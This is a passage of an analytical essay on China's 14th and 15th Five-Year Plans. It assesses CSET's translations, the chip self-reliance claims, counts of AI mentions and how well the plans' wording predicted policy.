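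Chen and Esposito partly deal with this by asking where each phrase first appeared. Of phrases more than ten years old at the time of the patent, 41% began in the United States and only 3% in China. Among newer phrases, China's share rose from 7% to 46%, while the American share fell from 21% to 12%. The change among newer phrases is the paper's best evidence for growing self-reliance. But most phrases in Chinese patents are old, and Chen and Esposito conclude that true "indigeneity" is "much further off".

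The data are also less complete for the most recent years, which is where the headline figure comes from. The papers come from a January 2024 snapshot, so the newest science is missing, and the patents for 2025 are incomplete. China's own share is also still only 26%, and the United States has 17%, so more than half of the science comes from other countries. China has become less dependent on the United States in particular, but calling that "self-reliant" overstates it.

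### Advanced chips

Reaching its goals for spending and patents did not by itself make China self-reliant in chips. Chip research helped China reach those goals, and Chinese semiconductor patents now rest more on Chinese than on American science, by Chen and Esposito's measure. But making chips also requires design software, very pure materials and extremely precise machines. In 2021, only the Dutch company ASML made the lithography machines for the most advanced chips, and it could not sell them to China.

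The same limit applies to Chen and Esposito's advice to Washington. They argue that restricting China's access to American science is losing its effect, which may well be true of papers and joint research. But their method can't detect machines, so it doesn't show that restrictions on machines are losing their effect too.

The Outline lists the chip technologies that China still lacked. Its entry on integrated circuits calls for design tools, "key equipment", high-purity materials and breakthroughs in advanced processing, and its table on manufacturing adds photoresists, the light-sensitive coatings used to print circuits. Five years later, the 15th plan claims that China has mastered a number of core technologies, without naming them in that passage. Its own entry on chips calls for the country to improve advanced manufacturing and to "accelerate the development of key equipment, materials,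 and components". The repetition suggests that officials did not believe they had closed the gap, though planners do repeat themselves out of habit and Chinese chipmakers may have improved a good deal in between.

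## How analysts have used the translation since 2021

The 14th plan ended at the end of 2025, but analysts still need its text to see what the 15th changes. Many of them read Chinese and can work without CSET's translation, so they may cite it only to give readers an English version.

*A Kínai Népköztársaság 15. ötéves terve* (Gergely Salát, 2026), a paper from the Hungarian Institute of International Affairs in Budapest, introduced China's 15th Five-Year Plan to Hungarian readers. Salát cites CSET's translation for the claim that the 14th plan set the main directions of China's development up to 2035, not just for its own five years. He concludes that the 15th plan can be read as adding detail to what the 14th outlined.

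The Outline supports the claim, but a little thinly, because only one paragraph of Article III covers the goals for 2035. The conclusion is Salát's own. He also gives a goal of doubling GDP per head between 2020 and 2035, without citing CSET for it. The 2021 paragraph has no such figure, only the goal of reaching the level of a mid-level developed country.

Salát's footnote is poor evidence that the translation influenced him. It links to CSET's web page without giving an article number, and the summary at the top of that page already mentions the section on 2035. He had published his own study of the 14th plan in April 2021, a month before CSET's translation, and he works on the 15th from the Chinese draft. For the Party's 2025 Proposal, he cites the state's English version, although CSET's annotated one had been out for six weeks.

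Other analysts discuss the plans without mentioning CSET. *China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), a short briefing by the Congressional Research Service (CRS) for members of the US Congress, refers readers to the service's own earlier briefing on the 14th plan. CRS also mistakenly says that China's legislature approved the new plan together with an "Outline of Long-Term Goals to 2035". Those goals were in the title of the 2021 document, but the title of the new plan, *中华人民共和国国民经济和社会发展第十五个五年规划纲要*, doesn't mention 2035.

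### The follow-on plans

CSET's translators used the Outline as the starting point for a small collection. In October 2022 CSET (2022) placed it at the head of six technology strategies, only one of which, on big data, was a follow-on plan to it. By August 2025 CSET (2025) had enough follow-on plans for an overview of their own:

| Follow-on plan | Chinese text | CSET's English | Main concerns |
|---|---|---|---|
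| Big data industry | Nov 2021 | Feb 2022 | Wider access to data, better data security |
| National standards | Dec 2021 | Jan 2022 | Bringing Chinese standards in line with international ones |
| Technology in transport, to 2035 | Jan 2022 | May 2023 | AI, blockchain and cloud computing in traffic and freight |
| Market for technology | Sept 2022 | Nov 2022 | Turning research into products, including research from abroad |
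| Education powerhouse, 2024–2035 | Jan 2025 | Aug 2025 | Ideology in schools, university research, AI teaching |
| Agricultural powerhouse, 2024–2035 | Apr 2025 | Apr 2025 | Farmland, seed stocks, home-grown biotechnology |

The delays vary a great deal. CSET had the agriculture plan in English within about three weeks but took nearly sixteen months over the transport plan, by which time a third of the period to that plan's first deadline had gone. (The overview also prints the agriculture plan's Chinese title under the education plan, so anyone who pastes it into a search engine will find the wrong document.)

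The collection has no 2021–2025 counterparts to two plans the Chinese government published for 2016–2020, one for science and technology innovation and one for strategic emerging industries. The emerging industries plan set numerical goals for some industries and listed the ministries responsible for each technology in an appendix. In 2022 CSET said it had not yet seen a comparable plan for 2021–2025 in either area. The 2025 overview lists neither plan and no longer includes that remark.

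This doesn't prove that there were no such plans. CSET describes the list as its most noteworthy translations, and it also omits the State Council's plan for the digital economy, which came out in January 2022. But Article LXIV of the Outline puts science and technology innovation first among the fields due to get a national plan with a timetable. Officials may well have written one without publishing it. In any case, foreign readers had less detail on science policy than five years earlier and had to rely more on the short tables in the Outline.

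### Six mentions of AI, or nine

In DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), a set of short comments by specialists, Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics counts 52 mentions of AI in the 15th Five-Year Plan and six in the 14th. He concludes that AI has gone from a "sideshow" to a key part of the government's ambitions.

Chorzempa's count of six mentions of AI is correct for the Outline's running text. The Chinese term, 人工智能, occurs twice in Article IV, twice in Article XV, and once each in Articles XVIII and LVII. The tables add three passages, on frontier research, digital industries and graduate training, which makes nine. A strict count of the term would be slightly higher, because the entry on AI as a digital industry repeats it. Chorzempa may have searched a copy without tables. The Ministry of Transport's website has such a copy, *中华人民共和国国民经济和社会发展第十四个五年规划和 2035 年远景目标纲要*,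 and a search of that copy finds the term six times.

If his count of 52 includes the tables in the new plan, mentions of AI rose five- or sixfold rather than almost ninefold. That is still a large rise, and length doesn't explain it, since the draft that went to the legislature had 142 pages in 2021 and, by Salát's count, 141 in 2026.

The count probably understates the change, because a search for 人工智能 ("artificial intelligence") misses 数智化 and 数智, which fuse "digital" with "intelligent". The title of the 2021 part on "digital China" uses 数字化 ("digitalization"). The corresponding title in the Chinese government's new plan uses the newer coinage 数智化, and one of the new plan's chapter titles uses 数智.

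The content of the new mentions matters more than their number. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society Policy Institute lists the main ones for DigiChina: an "AI+" programme to spread AI through industry, science and public services; very large computing clusters; government purchases of computing services; national collections of training data; and support for AI agents and for robots with AI. The 2021 Outline did ask for AI datasets and a national system of data centres, but it has none of these measures in anything like this form. The list of future industries has changed too. Triolo names five as the new top tier: embodied intelligence (AI in robots), quantum technology, brain-computer interfaces, 6G and nuclear fusion. Only quantum technology was on the 2021 list under the same name.

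The new plan also has a phrase about general-purpose AI (通用人工智能), the usual Chinese term for artificial general intelligence. Johanna Costigan, a writer who co-edited the DigiChina forum, translates the phrase as the "exploration of development pathways" towards such AI. She points out that the government's work report for 2026, which covers a single year, doesn't mention the subject, and infers that officials see general-purpose AI as a worthwhile but distant aim. Her inference is plausible, but a single phrase is weak evidence about timing.

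The ambition to build general-purpose AI is new in the 15th Five-Year Plan. CSET's translation of the 14th plan includes a platform for the "generalization" of AI, but "generalization" is a mistranslation.

### A harder tone

Triolo also finds the new plan "sharper" and "more security-driven". He argues that the 14th plan treated chips and AI as part of ordinary modernization because officials wrote it before the American export controls of 2022–2025 and before generative AI took off.

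Chorzempa is right about the direction but makes the 2021 plan sound calmer than it was. The United States had already cut Huawei off from advanced chips before the drafters finished. The Outline made self-reliance the "strategic support" for national development, called for technology that outsiders couldn't cut off, and gave economic security its own article. The martial language also predates the new plan. Chorzempa quotes "storm heavily fortified positions" from the new plan, probably a translation of 攻坚, and Article IV of the 2021 Outline uses the same word in a call to fight and win that kind of battle for key and core technologies.

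The change is clearer in the headings and some adjectives. The phrase "self-reliance and self-improvement" was in the opening sentence of the 2021 plan's part on innovation, and in the Chinese government's new plan it is in that part's title. The drafters also moved the part from second place to third, behind the one on industry, which fits Triolo's point about putting technology to use at scale. The 2021 text promised "major breakthroughs" in key and core technologies by 2035, while the new plan calls for "decisive breakthroughs" and, as CRS notes, "extraordinary measures" to reduce dependence on foreign technology. The cybersecurity passages now call for backup and disaster-recovery systems, which Mei Danowski of the consultancy Natto Thoughts describes as a first for a five-year plan.

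Ben Murphy, who edited CSET's translation, points out that Chinese universities and state institutes still make a larger share of their country's discoveries than their American counterparts do, and that companies often fail to turn the results into products. In his comment for DigiChina, he writes that the 14th plan had a "lone call" for strengthening companies' status as the "principal entities" of innovation, whereas the 15th devotes Chapter 10 to the idea. He takes this as a tacit admission that the problem is getting worse.

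The Outline only partly supports him. The exact phrase occurs once, in Article V, but that whole article is about innovation by companies, and the same sentence ends by calling for an innovation system with companies as its main body. The new Chapter 10 therefore replaces an old chapter on much the same subject. Murphy picks out two proposals from the new plan, giving companies more access to data from state-funded research and letting small firms use the results, but both are also in the 2021 Article V. He asks who will decide which companies get the data and how licensing fees will work, which were fair questions about the old plan too. Planners who repeat a proposal after five years have probably not solved the problem, but the repetition doesn't show that the problem has got worse.

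One of his examples does show a shift. The new plan gives leading companies more freedom to choose technical routes and decide how to spend money on state-funded projects. In 2021, Article VI promised almost the same freedom to leading researchers as individuals. He is also right about commercial spaceflight. The articles of the Outline mention it only once, in a clause about launch sites, and it is now one of ten "new industries".

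CRS reads the same plan as expanding the role of state-owned firms, and of the Party inside companies generally, while Murphy describes a state handing power to companies. These readings are in tension, but both can be true because many of the leading companies belong to the state, and a private company can gain control over its research budget while its Party committee gains influence over the company.

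Some of the differences that appear in English are real, but others come from the translation. Murphy translates the same Chinese term (主体地位) as "principal entities" in the old plan and "mainstay status" in the new one. Danowski, in the same DigiChina forum, describes China building itself into a manufacturing "superpower", where CSET's translators use "powerhouse".

### Does the wording predict policy?

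All of these comparisons assume that a plan's wording has some bearing on what the government does. CRS largely takes this for granted, saying that the plan guides officials and companies at every level and that the industries in it "are to receive preferential financial and policy support". Murphy is more sceptical and calls the new plan "long on aspirations and short on specifics". Triolo thinks five-year plans stopped being real planning long ago and now offer high-level guidance, with a good deal of freedom in how to follow it.

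Salát explains how the plan can guide officials and investors without orders. In his account, local officials read it to learn what Beijing wants, because their promotion depends on delivering it. Investors read it to learn in which sectors they can expect subsidies, cheap loans and cheap energy. He notes that the government changed the Chinese word for "plan" in the title from 计划 (*jihua*), the command economy's term, to 规划 (*guihua*), which is closer to a development programme.

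The record of the 14th plan is mixed:

- **Solar power.** The Outline called for much more wind and solar power but set no figure for capacity. Jeremy Wallace, a China scholar at Johns Hopkins University, adds up about 950 gigawatts of new solar capacity over the five years, a quantity he calls "once-unfathomable". Nobody could have got that from the text. The share of non-fossil energy, for which the plan did set a target of about 20%, came in at only 21.7%, because the new clean power mostly met new demand and displaced little coal.
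- **Data centres.** The Outline asked for a national system organised around a few hubs. Local governments then raced to build their own, according to Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China, often without checking whether they had the electricity or the customers. The new plan tells them to build in an "orderly" way.
- **Self-driving cars.** The Outline told officials only to "explore" a framework for regulating driverless vehicles. They set up limited zones for trials and gradually wrote rules on liability and insurance. Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, reports that robotaxis have now expanded to more than 20 Chinese cities.
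- **Generative AI.** The Outline has nothing on it, and it became the most important technology of the period.

The plan's wording was a fair guide to where effort would go, but a poor guide to how much that effort would achieve. It was no guide at all to a technology the drafters hadn't anticipated.

Even when a policy matches the plan's wording, the plan may not have caused it. Charles Sun, a fellow at the Yale School of Management, gives DigiChina the example of Zhipu, a Chinese AI company that adapted its models to Huawei's and Cambricon's chips before the 15th plan was final. It did so because public-sector customers had in effect begun to require it. Analysts can predict agencies' behaviour rather well from a plan that records what those agencies are already doing, even though the plan may not have changed that behaviour much.

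Sun therefore looks at the incentives around the plan. The Finance Ministry has proposed a 20% discount for domestic products when officials compare bids. If a Chinese supplier asks 100 yuan and a foreign one 90, officials would treat the Chinese bid as 80, and it would win. Some data centres that run on Chinese AI chips reportedly pay up to 50% less for power. Article V of the 2021 plan already called for government purchasing to support innovative products. That clause was easy to overlook, but such clauses become much better predictors once a ministry attaches a percentage to them.

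The government can also succeed in steering companies toward poor investments. Salát describes provinces and cities that, to meet their targets, borrowed heavily for projects of little use, and Sun worries that the technical bets behind the chip subsidies may be wrong.

### The 15th plan in English

When Salát published his paper at the end of March 2026, the draft of the new Outline was available only in Chinese. At least two English versions have appeared since. EUCLERA, the EU-funded project on Chinese legal reform, produced one, and Sinocism, a newsletter on Chinese politics, made another with Anthropic's AI model Claude. Zichen Wang had similarly used DeepL for his excerpts in Pekingnology in 2021.

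CSET's February 2026 translation covers the Party's Proposal, which came before the Outline and lacks its targets. Readers who want the 15th plan's numbers in English need another source and would do well to check its units. Salát's Hungarian table has the same tenfold error in energy capacity as EUCLERA's. It also gives grain capacity as 1.39 hundred million tons, a fifth of the real amount, because the Chinese figure is in trillions of catties.
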